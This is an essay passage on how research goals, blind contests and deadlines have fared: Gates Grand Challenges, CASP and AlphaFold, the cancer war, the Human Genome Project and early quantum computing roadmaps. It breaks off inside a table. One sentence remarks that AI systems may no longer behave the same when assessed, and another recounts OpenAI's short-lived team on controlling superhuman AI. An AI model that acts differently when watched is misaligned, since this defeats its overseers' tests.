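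In 2008 the foundation added Grand Challenges Explorations, which accepted two-page applications and required no preliminary data. Winners got $100,000 to try an idea, and those who succeeded could apply for up to $1 million more. The small first stage let the foundation back many unlikely ideas and find out cheaply which ones had promise. Because $100,000 pays only for an early experiment, success at that stage justified more funding but gave little evidence that the idea would ever help a patient.

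### The ten-year verdict

Five years after the first grants, Gates said he had expected some of the ideas to be saving lives by then, but that it would take about another ten years. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’* reported that he used the word "naive" four times at the tenth-anniversary meeting in Seattle in 2014. The foundation had spent $1 billion under the Grand Challenges name, and no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives in the developing world.

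This verdict was harsh, but the timing made it almost inevitable. A new vaccine commonly takes more than ten years to go from the laboratory to the clinic, and the first grants were nine years old. Gates explained that an idea has to get through clinical trials and be manufactured cheaply, and then people in poor countries have to accept it. The board had asked in 2003 whether solutions would suit poor countries, but choosing suitable solutions doesn't make clinical trials any quicker.

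The clearest success came from one of the 2005 grants, which went to Scott O'Neill, an Australian biologist. He wanted to infect mosquitoes with a bacterium called Wolbachia to shorten their lives, so that they would die before they could pass on dengue fever. His team then discovered that the bacterium also stops the virus from multiplying inside the mosquito, and this became the basis of the method. In the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, researchers released infected mosquitoes in 12 of 24 districts, chosen at random. Dengue was 77% less common in those districts than in the other 12, according to results published in 2021.

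This counts in favour of the programme, because an ordinary grant committee might well have refused to pay for releasing infected mosquitoes over a city. It also shows the weakness of asking applicants for a critical path in advance, since O'Neill's project worked by a different path from the one he proposed. Other challenges have not been met. Health workers still keep most childhood vaccines cold and give infants several doses, though the first two challenges were meant to end both practices.

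Outsiders had doubted the approach from the beginning. At the launch, David Dickson, editor of the science news site SciDev.Net, compared it with the American War on Cancer, which had cost almost $50 billion over three decades without winning, and hoped the new project would avoid the same result (Dickson 2003). The historian Anne-Emanuelle Birn argued in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the challenges treated health as a technical matter and neglected the social and political conditions that make people ill. A decade later the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, an American watchdog, made a similar case for social justice and health equity as the new grand challenges, and described the original programme as venture capitalism adapted to international development (NCRP 2015).

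The critics were right about the definition, which covered only new technology, so a proposal to pay nurses better would not have qualified. Often people lacked access to technology that already existed. Measles killed about half a million people in 2003, mostly children, although there had been an effective vaccine for 40 years. The objection is weaker against the foundation as a whole, which was also spending heavily on getting existing vaccines to children. New technology could also help a weak health system, as a vaccine that needs no refrigerator would.

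Gates (2023) gave a more cheerful account in *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, a speech in Dakar for the programme's twentieth anniversary. He recalled that when he started, two million people a year were dying of AIDS and another two and a half million of malaria and tuberculosis, while companies and laboratories were developing almost no new treatments for most infectious diseases. This gap makes it more plausible that the money paid for work that nobody else would have funded, but it doesn't show that naming 14 challenges was a better way to spend the money than giving it to good malaria researchers. The format's popularity doesn't show that either. Grand Challenges Canada, itself an offshoot, lists India, Brazil, Israel, South Africa and Peru among the countries that started their own versions, most of them before the first programme had results.

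### Choosing questions about cancer

Varmus tried a different approach when he became director of the US National Cancer Institute in 2010. He used his Provocative Questions initiative to find puzzles that researchers had neglected or that a recent advance had made it possible to tackle. Scientists suggested questions at workshops and on a website, and in 2011 the institute chose 24 and invited ordinary grant applications to work on them. One question was how obesity contributes to cancer risk. Another was why chemotherapy alone cures some cancers that have already spread but fails against most others.

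Answering these questions requires an explanation, whereas the global health board asked for a tool. That makes sense for a disease that scientists understand less well than measles, since nobody can plan a way around an obstacle they haven't identified. It also makes the results harder to judge. Researchers can always learn a little more about obesity and cancer, and a laboratory already studying the subject could submit much the same proposal under a new heading. The institute revised the questions several times over the following decade, which was probably easier than determining which ones had been answered.

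Cancer Grand Challenges gives large grants to a few teams. The charity Cancer Research UK started it in 2015, and its advisory panel was chaired by Richard Klausner, who had been on the global health board's executive committee. The National Cancer Institute joined in 2020. The panel publishes a handful of challenges, international teams compete to take them on, and a winning team gets up to about £20 million over five years. The organisers don't have to fund every challenge, and in 2017 they chose four teams to work on three of the first seven.

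One of those teams studies DCIS, in which abnormal cells appear in the milk ducts of the breast. Surgeons usually remove the cells, but in many women they would never have become dangerous. The team's challenge was to tell which cases would. Unlike most challenges in medicine, this one has an archive of tissue that hospitals stored from women diagnosed years ago, along with records of what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can try to predict the outcome from the old tissue and then check the record.

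### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Experimenters can work out the shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but a single protein can take years. John Moult told Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, "Either you have the answer, or you have nothing." Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to find out which computer methods could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone.

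They have run it every two years since. CASP (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to solve soon, and keep them out of papers, databases and conference talks.
2. The organisers publish the sequences over several months.
3. Teams send in predicted structures before a deadline.
4. The experimental structures arrive, and software compares every prediction with them.
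5. Independent assessors interpret the scores. They may not compete in the category they judge.
6. The teams meet to discuss the results. A team that has not sent in a description of its method gets no talk and no recognition.

The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT. Software lays the prediction over the real structure and counts how many amino acids are in nearly the right place, using one carbon atom in each to mark its position. The usual version averages four counts:

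GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction puts 40 of them within 1 ångström, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and 90 within 8. Its score is 270 / 4 = 67.5. A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything in the 20s bears little resemblance to the real shape.

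The GDT rewards partial success, which a prize for a complete solution can't do. It also tolerates local errors. If a method gets the whole protein right apart from a loose tail, the tail would make the average distance very large but would lower the GDT only by the tail's share of the chain.

### The slow years and AlphaFold

Chen reports that scores generally stayed between the 30s and the 50s until 2020, which was discouraging. These must be the scores for hard proteins, because teams did much better when they could copy the known shape of a close relative.

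Moult thinks the test was useful even then, because without clear evidence that some fashionable methods were "duds", researchers would have stayed with them for years. One idea that held up was to compare a protein with its relatives in other species. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, and by 2016 teams were using machine learning to find such pairs.

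DeepMind, Google's AI company, entered its AlphaFold system in 2018 and came first. On the hardest class, it modelled 24 of 43 protein sections with high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next best team. In 2020 DeepMind entered a redesigned AlphaFold, whose median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. A score around 90 means that a prediction matches an experimental result about as closely as two experiments match each other, which left little room for improvement. By The Decoder's count, about 70 of nearly 100 predictions were as accurate as experiments. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

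CASP deserves only part of the credit for AI's success at predicting protein structures. Sosnick (2023) lists three features that made the problem attractive for AI: an enormous number of possible answers to search, over 100,000 known structures to learn from, and an easy measure of success. CASP supplied the measure, but the structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since the 1970s and that no contest could have replaced.

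There is good evidence, though, that CASP's measure of success mattered to DeepMind. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Moult told Randolph that the company chose protein structure because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, both to itself and to the world. Moult founded CASP, so he has an interest in believing this, but the company's conduct fits his account. It entered CASP in the same year that it began the project, and offered no other proof of success that was nearly as convincing. Without CASP, a claim to have solved protein folding would have met the usual scepticism, and the argument might have lasted years.

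The rule about methods helped spread the result. DeepMind outlined its approach at the 2020 conference, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington used the outline to build a similar system. Both teams published in July 2021.

### After the breakthrough

The organisers now describe their original problem as mostly finished. In the 2024 round, at least one team predicted each overall fold correctly. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* called the problem "nearly solved" for single domains (parts of a protein that fold as one compact unit), but still found weaknesses, for example where one chain changes shape because another is attached to it. Many proteins change shape as they work, or work only when joined to other molecules. CASP lists several areas where AI methods still do badly, including antibodies attached to their targets and the binding of possible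 drugs.

The results for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, show why the test is still worth running. In the 2024 round and a follow-up contest, AI methods usually predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and both failed badly when no similar structure was already known. These results contradicted earlier claims that AI had solved RNA structures too.

The organisers keep the test hard by changing the targets. For the 2026 round, the CASP call for targets gave laboratories the rule of thumb that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. These changes make progress hard to track, so the assessors also apply the previous round's criteria where they can. Suitable targets are harder to find too, because experimenters solve the structures of many ordinary proteins but far fewer of the difficult kinds that the organisers now want.

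Results from the 2026 round came out at the end of November, when the teams met in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin had taken several first places, including one for antibodies and other immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their answers. The report relies on the centre's own account and gives ranks without scores, so it doesn't show whether the team solved the problems on which it came first.

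CASP nearly ran out of money. Its main grant from the NIH was $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to AI Analytics' *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, and the grant period ended on 31 May 2025. Seven weeks later the organisers announced on CASP's *Message Board* (2025) that they were in difficulty and that Google DeepMind had made a one-time gift to keep them going. The gift had no conditions and the assessors remain independent, but it is uncomfortable for a blind test to depend on money from its most famous entrant. It is also strange that anyone let so small a grant lapse. The Gates Foundation's first 43 grants would have funded CASP at that rate for more than 600 years.

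DeepMind has since moved on. In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had dissolved the AlphaFold team, though a spokesperson told Randolph that many members had left it more than a year earlier. A clean measure of success had attracted the company and also let it judge when to leave. Success is harder to show on the problems that remain.

### Conditions for a good blind test

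CASP could tell success from failure after every round, and the global health board could not do so after ten years. The table sets out the differences:

| Condition | Protein structures | Global health challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An answer exists | A laboratory is about to find it | Nobody knows whether the vaccine or crop is possible |
| Entrants have not seen it | Laboratories keep it confidential until predictions are in | There is nothing to hide |
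| Comparing is cheap | Software scores a prediction at once | A trial takes years and thousands of people |
| There are many cases | About 1,300 targets in 16 rounds | Each product needs its own trial |
| The score matches the aim | A closer shape is nearly always more useful | A strong immune response may not protect anyone |

The comparison is partly unfair to the health programme. CASP is cheap because governments fund the protein experiments that supply its answers, and without that funding its organisers would have nothing to test. Health researchers can also test their inventions rigorously, as they did in the Yogyakarta trial. But that result came 16 years after the grant, too late to help the foundation decide which of its other projects to stop.

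Biologists have copied the format wherever they can find answers to withhold from the competing teams. Bigler-Coyne mentions two offshoots, one on how proteins bind to each other and one on what proteins do. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, which asks teams to predict how a human cell reacts when researchers turn down one of its genes. The institute had measured the effects of 300 such changes. It released 150 for training and 50 for a public leaderboard, and held back 100 for the final ranking. Keeping a separate set for the final ranking matters because a team that can check its score repeatedly will gradually fit its method to the leaderboard, even without seeing the answers.

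The Arc Institute had to pay for the data used to check predictions and decide what counts as a close prediction. Software can check a predicted protein structure by overlaying it on the measured one, but a cell's reaction involves thousands of genes, some of which hardly matter, so two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same entries differently.

Even a well-designed blind test covers only cases like the ones in it. Proteins behave the same whether or not anyone is assessing them, but this is no longer safe to assume of AI systems. CASP's organisers have reached the limit of their method with proteins that move between many shapes. For some of these, experimenters can supply only blurred or indirect measurements, so the assessors calculate what measurements a correct prediction would produce and compare them with the real ones. A mismatch may mean that the prediction is wrong or that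 the measurements are too poor to judge it.

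## How deadlines worked for the genome and failed for cancer

Unlike the Gates Foundation and the organisers of CASP, people in the United States have promised to solve two other problems in biology by set dates. In 1969 campaigners wanted a cure for cancer by 1976, and in 1990 two government agencies set out to read all the DNA in a human cell by 2005. Scientists declared the DNA sequence finished in 2003. The American Cancer Society (2026) estimated that cancer would still kill about 626,000 Americans in 2026.

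### A cure for the Bicentennial

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, founded by the philanthropist Mary Lasker, paid for a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and the Washington Post headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The committee pointed out that the government spent 21 times as much on space research as on cancer research. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who thought that a cure lacked only the will, money and "comprehensive planning" that had gone into the moon landing. It proposed conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

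The committee cited evidence that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and cause temporary remission in another 17. This was progress, but it gave no indication of how to cure the rest.

In 1957 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) was already spending almost half its budget on testing thousands of chemical compounds as possible drugs, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. The testing programme's director predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow". By the 1980s scientists had about thirty useful drugs, which worked especially well in children.

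Congress passed resolutions in 1970 calling for a cure for cancer by 1976. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the moon.

### What Congress gave the cancer institute

Lasker's allies wanted a new agency like NASA. Congress settled on a compromise that kept the NCI inside the NIH but gave it unusual independence. The main provisions are in the U.S. Congress' *The National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971):

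- The NCI's director sends a budget request straight to the president. The head of the NIH may comment on it but not change it.
- A panel of three people meets at least 12 times a year and tells the president immediately about any delay.
- The director may set up 15 new cancer centres, each with up to $5 million a year for running costs.
- Congress authorised $400 million for 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974, plus smaller sums for cancer control.

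These powers would help if bureaucracy and money were holding researchers back. They could not help much if nobody knew what to try.

The Act set no date for a cure. Congress said only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment would be available. But the public had already heard a cure promised for 1976. *A document in perspective* (Brawley, 2021) describes the triumphal tone of the NCI director's 1975 progress report.

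### Counting the deaths

In *Progress Against Cancer*, Bailar and Smith (1986) tried to measure the results. The number of Americans who died of cancer each year rose by 56% between 1962 and 1982, partly because the population grew and aged. The death rate adjusted for both changes still rose by 8.7%, from 170.2 to 185.1 per 100,000 people.

They preferred death rates to survival rates because earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates without helping patients live longer. If a doctor finds a tumour two years sooner, the patient lives two years longer after the diagnosis even if the treatment achieves nothing. Doctors also find growths that would never have caused harm, and those patients count as survivors.

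Bailar and Smith called 35 years of effort focused on treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention. The cancer death rate had risen 8% since 1950, but excluding lung cancer, it had fallen 13%. Deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had also fallen, for reasons that had little to do with treatment, and when Bailar and Smith left those out too, the rate had barely changed.

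Several oncologists replied that people who died in 1982 had often been treated in the early 1970s, before the Act could have helped. Another letter pointed out that death rates had fallen in every age group under 50. The oncologists were right about the delay between treatment and death, but that delay also meant that nobody could have judged by 1976 whether the programme was working.

When Bailar repeated the exercise with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), death rates were "barely declining" (University of Chicago Chronicle, 1997). The rate had peaked in 1991, and by 2023 it had fallen by 34%. *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel et al., 2026) estimates that 4.8 million fewer Americans died of cancer than if the rate had stayed at its peak, and credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. About two-thirds of the people spared were men, whose death rate had climbed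 highest because of cigarettes, so the drop in smoking probably accounts for a large share of the decline. Treatment has contributed more in the past decade.

Bailar and Smith were therefore too gloomy about the future and largely right about prevention. The deadlines fared worse:

| Goal | Announced | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cure | 1970 | 1976 | The death rate was still rising |
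| Half the death rate | 1980s | 2000 | The rate fell by less than 1% a year in the 1990s |
| No suffering or death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | About 596,000 Americans died of cancer that year |
| Half the death rate | 2022 | 2047 | The rate would have to fall by about 2.7% a year, twice the average since 1991 |

### What the Act paid for

Defenders of the Act say it paid for the molecular biology behind later drugs. Frank Rauscher, who ran the NCI from 1972 to 1976, argued in a statement published by the Cancer History Project that one of the Act's most important legacies may be the discovery of oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous.

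The NCI had been looking for viruses that cause human cancer since the mid-1960s, and the Act let it expand the search. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, who later chaired the Gates Foundation's board on grand challenges, received some of the money for this search. In 1976 they and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from the chicken's own cells. This meant ordinary genes could cause cancer when something went wrong with them.

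One such gene causes chronic myeloid leukaemia. Researchers identified it partly through a mouse virus that carried a version of the same gene, and drug designers then looked for a molecule to block the protein it makes. This led to imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001. Five-year survival for this leukaemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% among people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Siegel and colleagues attribute the improvement to imatinib and similar drugs.

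This is a good defence of the spending, although some of the work would have gone ahead without the Act. It doesn't support setting a deadline, because the researchers looking for viruses found something more useful instead, and the drug arrived 25 years after the date promised for a cure.

### Three billion letters by 2005

The NIH and the Department of Energy started the Human Genome Project in 1990, expecting to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total. Congress had authorised three times that annual sum for cancer in 1974, before adjusting for inflation, so a larger budget does not explain the genome project's success.

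The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters called bases. Sequencing it was too slow and expensive at first, so scientists began by making maps. A genetic map orders markers by how often people inherit them together, and a physical map places landmarks along the DNA itself.

Early in the Human Genome Project, Anderson's *Creation Of Linkage Map Falters, Posing Delay For Genome Project* reported that the genetic map was several years behind schedule and that researchers were tired of the drudgery. Then laboratories began using a new kind of marker that they could copy and measure quickly. The agencies replaced their first five-year plan in 1993, two years early, and the map came out in 1994, ahead of schedule.

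The project's plans contained numbers that anyone could check. This table compares the 1993 targets with what laboratories around the world had achieved by October 1998, when the agencies published the next plan:

| Measure | Target set in 1993 for 1998 | Achieved by October 1998 | New target for 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacing of genetic markers (centimorgans) | 2 to 5 | 1 | Already met |
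| Landmarks on the physical map | 30,000 | 52,000 | Already met |
| Finished sequence, all species | 80 million bases | 291 million | The whole human sequence, plus other species |
| Sequencing capacity per year | 50 million bases | 90 million, at about $0.50 a base | 500 million, at $0.25 a base or less |

(Two markers a centimorgan apart become separated in about 1% of the egg or sperm cells that a parent makes.)

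The Human Genome Project missed some of its targets. Collins and Galas (1993), in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, admitted that the goal of supporting 600 trainees a year had proved unattainable because too few places could teach the mixture of subjects, and they dropped the numerical target. They also reported that the project had received $170.6 million that year, while planners had projected a need for $218.9 million.

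By October 1998 scientists had finished only about 6% of the human sequence. At 90 million bases a year, the rest would have taken about 30 years. The planners still moved the deadline up from 2005 to 2003, the 50th anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure. The new deadline was ambitious but reasonable, because they knew how many bases remained and what each one cost. Cutting the price from 50 cents a base to 25 would reduce the cost of sequencing 3 billion bases from $1.5 billion to $750 million.

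The planners also set a quality standard so that laboratories could not meet the deadline with careless work. Finished sequence could contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and laboratories had to record the size and position of any gap they could not close.

Scientists at the time greatly overestimated the number of human genes. *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership*, an early report by Anderson, put it at about 100,000, whereas the current count is around 20,000. The mistake did not disrupt the schedule because the laboratories measured progress in bases, and they could finish sequencing the genome without knowing how many genes it contained.

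### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for a fraction of the public project's budget. The public laboratories mapped long pieces of DNA and sequenced them one at a time. Celera planned to break the whole genome into small fragments and have computers fit them together where they overlapped. This method was faster but more prone to mistakes where the same sequence appears in many places.

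Celera wanted to sell access to its data, while the public project gave its data away. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the public project's scientists had agreed to put any new stretch of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 bases online, preferably within 24 hours. Celera could therefore use the public data to build its own version of the genome, but the public laboratories could not use Celera's data in the same way.

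The race sped up the public project. Its leaders moved the deadline for a rough draft from the end of 2001 to spring 2000, and in June 2000 President Clinton announced both teams' drafts at the White House. The public project declared the sequence finished in April 2003, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. In 2004 its scientists reported that the sequence had 341 gaps and about one error in 100,000 bases, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed.

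It is hard to say how much of this the original deadline caused. Celera's announcement came first, and both teams used a new sequencing machine from Celera's parent company. Someone would surely have sequenced the genome within a few years of 2003 anyway.

The public project had a clearer effect on who could use the results. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) studied genes that at first only Celera had sequenced. Academics could look up the sequences for free but could not freely redistribute them, and companies had to pay for commercial use. These restrictions ended when the public project sequenced the same genes, which it did by 2003. Williams found that Celera's terms reduced later research on those genes and the development of products such as diagnostic tests by 20–30%, and that the effect outlasted the restrictions.

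Celera's genes might have been less interesting, but Williams still found an effect when she compared the same genes before and after they became free. Her estimates are relative to a world in which the genes had been public from the start, not one in which nobody had sequenced them until later. In 2019 she and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had little effect on later research on average, so the harm may have come from Celera's particular terms rather than from ownership in general. Even so, two years of mild restrictions seem to have done lasting damage, which makes daily release look like one of the project's best decisions.

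The "finished" sequence of 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, mostly highly repetitive DNA that the machines of the time could not piece together. In 2022 an international group filled nearly all of the gaps, using machines that read much longer stretches of DNA. This added about 200 million bases and 99 genes that probably make proteins. The planners had allowed for gaps from the beginning. If they had promised every base by 2003, they would have missed the deadline by nearly 20 years.

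### A share of the budget for ethics

James Watson, the NIH genome programme's first director, promised in 1988 to spend part of its money on the project's social consequences. The NIH set aside 3% of its genome budget at first and later 5%, and the Department of Energy set aside 3%. This work became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

Advisers to the genome project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) chose four subjects: the privacy of genetic information, its safe use in medicine, its fair use by organisations such as insurers, and education. Unlike the project's laboratories, ELSI researchers had no numerical targets. The 1993 goals asked them to "identify and define issues" and to develop policy options, but nobody had to adopt the options.

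Critics of the genome project's ethics programme mainly complained that scholars wrote hundreds of papers but no regulator was in place to act on them. In a 1995 chapter subtitled *A Missed Opportunity?*, Kathi Hanna asked whether a grant programme could do the work of a policymaking body. Critics also worried about independence, since the genome project's leaders controlled the money and their grantees had little reason to ask whether the project should slow down.

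ELSI did create a community of experts before many genetic tests reached the market, and most new technologies arrive without one. Its supporters also point to the 2008 law that bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genes. But members of Congress had been introducing such bills since 1995 for their own reasons, so ELSI deserves only some of the credit.

Reserving part of a budget helps only if the recipients control that part and can get someone to act on what they find. In 2023, OpenAI similarly promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, with the goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The 20% was a much larger share than ELSI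 received, but it gave the team less protection than a line in a government budget would have.

### Why only one of them suited a date

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods. He agreed that the usual explanations, politics and bad organisation, mattered, but thought they left out how uneven human know-how is. Engineers in 1961 knew roughly how to build a bigger rocket, but nobody had an equally reliable method of, for example, teaching every child to read.

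When Farber said that cancer researchers lacked only will, money and planning, he made the mistake that Nelson described. In 1971 scientists did not know how a normal cell becomes cancerous, and cancer is about 200 diseases, so a cure for one might do nothing for the rest. The genome project did not need a comparable discovery, because Frederick Sanger had invented a workable way of sequencing DNA in 1977. The project's laboratories mostly used versions of his chemistry until the end, while engineers made it faster and cheaper.

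A measure of success is useful only if it responds to the work quickly enough for a manager to act on it. A sequencing laboratory could see within a week how many bases it had finished and change its methods. Cancer research also had a measure, the death rate, but a researcher might wait 20 years to see an effect on it, and even then smoking might explain the change.

Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian who has written about the genome project, made a similar distinction in The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). Some useful grand challenges are like Hilbert's problems, which expose gaps in knowledge. Others require engineers to do something on a much larger scale than before, and he put the genome among these. He thought curing cancer fit neither type, because it is a practical and clinical problem that science and technology can probably solve only in part.

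*Public R&D and Social Challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) argues that the Manhattan Project and the moon landing are poor models for problems such as climate change. In both programmes the government was the only customer, so it could choose one design, pay whatever it cost and declare the job done. A new energy technology has to suit millions of buyers who care about price and will use it in different ways, so the paper recommends steadier funding and more decentralised experiments. The argument applies to cancer too, since a treatment has to work in thousands of hospitals and people have to give up smoking for themselves.

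The genome project met its deadline partly because its goal was modest. Politicians' larger promises for it fared no better than those of the cancer campaigners. Clinton said in 2000 that the genome would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the NIH's part of the work, conceded that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

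### What a missed date costs

In February 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He compared it to the moon landing and said that the growth of knowledge about cancer "almost mimics Moore's Law for chips". But chipmakers had a method that doubled the number of transistors every few years. The cancer death rate was falling by about 1% a year, though knowledge about cancer may well have been growing exponentially.

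Cook-Deegan said of promises to eliminate cancer, "Been there, haven't done that." Von Eschenbach explained that he was not promising to eliminate cancer itself, but Cook-Deegan replied that ending all cancer deaths would require either preventing every cancer or having fully effective treatments for all of them.

Once an official has named a date, politicians may assume that more money can bring it forward. In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked von Eschenbach what it would take to reach the 2015 goal five years sooner, and von Eschenbach published the institute's response in *Director's Update* (2005). Nobody had a sound plan for reaching the goal by 2015, so nobody could have said how an extra billion dollars would change the date.

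The damage to public trust is harder to show. Cook-Deegan thought the promises of 1971 did little harm and no good, but that "dented credibility" reduces a field's political influence. The doctor and writer Jerome Groopman described patients caught in a "cycle of euphoria and despair". Yet the NCI kept its funding after 1976, and by 2003 its budget was about $4 billion, the largest of any NIH institute. The two directors before von Eschenbach set no deadlines for curing cancer and avoided talking about a war, which suggests they thought the broken promises had done some harm.

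A deadline can also shift funding towards work that looks quick. Unlike research into how a cell becomes cancerous, testing compounds is easy to organise and gives a total to report every year. In 1974 a committee led by the biologist Norton Zinder criticised the NCI's virus programme for awarding much of its money through contracts to a small circle of laboratories, with too little outside review. The deadline cannot have caused all of this, because the mass testing of compounds began in the 1950s and the virus programme in the 1960s. But the promise to cure cancer in five years made it harder to argue for research that might take 20 years.

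The genome project faced similar pressure. Its rush to produce a draft took effort away from the slower, more laborious work of finishing the sequence. The draft still helped people looking for genes, and the error limit and list of gaps showed how much work remained. The cancer programme had no comparable way to measure its remaining work. Cancer Grand Challenges now avoids the problem by not promising a cure. Another option is to tie a goal to a condition instead of a date.

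## How roadmaps fare before the technology exists

When the genome project's planners set their deadline, biologists could already sequence DNA and mainly needed to do it more cheaply. In 2002, a panel of physicists set target dates for developing a quantum computer, although most groups in the field were still working with a single quantum bit. Experimenters met the panel's first goals 14 to 17 years late, and companies are now competing to build the machine. In 2007, supporters of molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects by putting each atom in a chosen place, published a roadmap to machines that existed only in calculations. It attracted little money.

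### Five requirements for any quantum computer

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, and several qubits can share a joint state that none of them has separately. A large enough quantum computer could use these effects to factor very big numbers, and much of the world's encryption relies on that being too hard. But a qubit loses its combination of 0 and 1 on contact with its surroundings (decoherence), and every operation can introduce an error.

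By 2000 physicists had proposed making qubits from trapped ions, particles of light, superconducting circuits and much else. In *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation* (2000), David DiVincenzo, a physicist at IBM, set out what any of them would have to provide:

1. Qubits that physicists understand well and can make in large numbers.
2. A way to put the qubits into a known starting state, such as all zeros.
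3. Qubits that hold their state for much longer than one operation takes.
4. A set of basic operations that can be combined into any computation.
5. A way to read out a particular qubit.

He added two requirements for machines that communicate. They must be able to turn a stationary qubit into a travelling one and deliver it intact.

The list does not mention any material, so a reviewer can hold an ion trap and a superconducting circuit to the same standard. It is less helpful about how good the hardware has to be, because "much longer" could mean a hundred times or a billion times, and the required ratio comes from a theorem.

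### Why small experiments could predict a large machine

In 1995, physicists worked out how to correct quantum errors. The method spreads one "logical" qubit over several physical ones and measures extra qubits to find where an error happened without revealing the stored information. But the correction steps also cause errors, so a bigger code might do more harm than good. The threshold theorem, proved in 1996, gives a condition under which correction works. As *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) explains it, a quantum computer can run a computation of any size as reliably as desired if the error rates of its components are all below some fixed value.

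The surface code, which many groups now use, arranges qubits on a square grid where each interacts only with its neighbours. Its size is measured by its distance d, the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information unnoticed. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Roughly,

logical error rate ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p_th the threshold and A a constant. Each increase of 2 in the distance therefore divides the logical error rate by the same factor, Λ = p_th / p.

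A surface code of distance d needs d² qubits to hold the information and d² − 1 to check it. Suppose a code of distance 7, with 97 qubits, fails once in a thousand cycles of correction, and Λ is 2. Ten steps halve the error ten times, which divides it by 1,024 and brings it to about one in a million. The distance is then 27 and the code has 1,457 qubits. The answer depends heavily on Λ:

| Λ | Steps to reach one in a million | Final distance | Physical qubits |
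| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 577 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 | 1,457 |
| 1.2 | 38 | 83 | 13,777 |
| 0.8 | Never, since each step makes the error worse | None | None |

A laboratory with a hundred qubits can measure Λ and estimate what a useful machine would require, much as the genome planners could work out their costs from the price of sequencing one base. The estimate depends on the large assumption that the kinds of errors will not change as the machine grows.

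Theorists also made the target easier to reach. In earlier designs where qubits interacted only with their neighbours, the threshold was about 0.001% errors per operation or lower. For the surface code it is about 0.75%, hundreds of times higher. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) reports simulated thresholds from 0.5% to 1.14%, depending on the assumptions about errors.

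### Goals for 2007 and 2012

The American roadmap for quantum computing came from the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the intelligence agencies. Those agencies had an obvious interest in a machine that could break codes. ARDA's panel of 18 experts, including DiVincenzo, met in January 2002, published a first version of the roadmap that December and revised it in April 2004 as *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap*.

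The panel wanted several kinds of hardware to be good enough by 2012 for researchers to test algorithms and designs on them. It called this "a desired outcome, not a prediction" and set technical goals that would need about ten physical qubits by 2007 and about 50 by 2012.

| Goal | Date set | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
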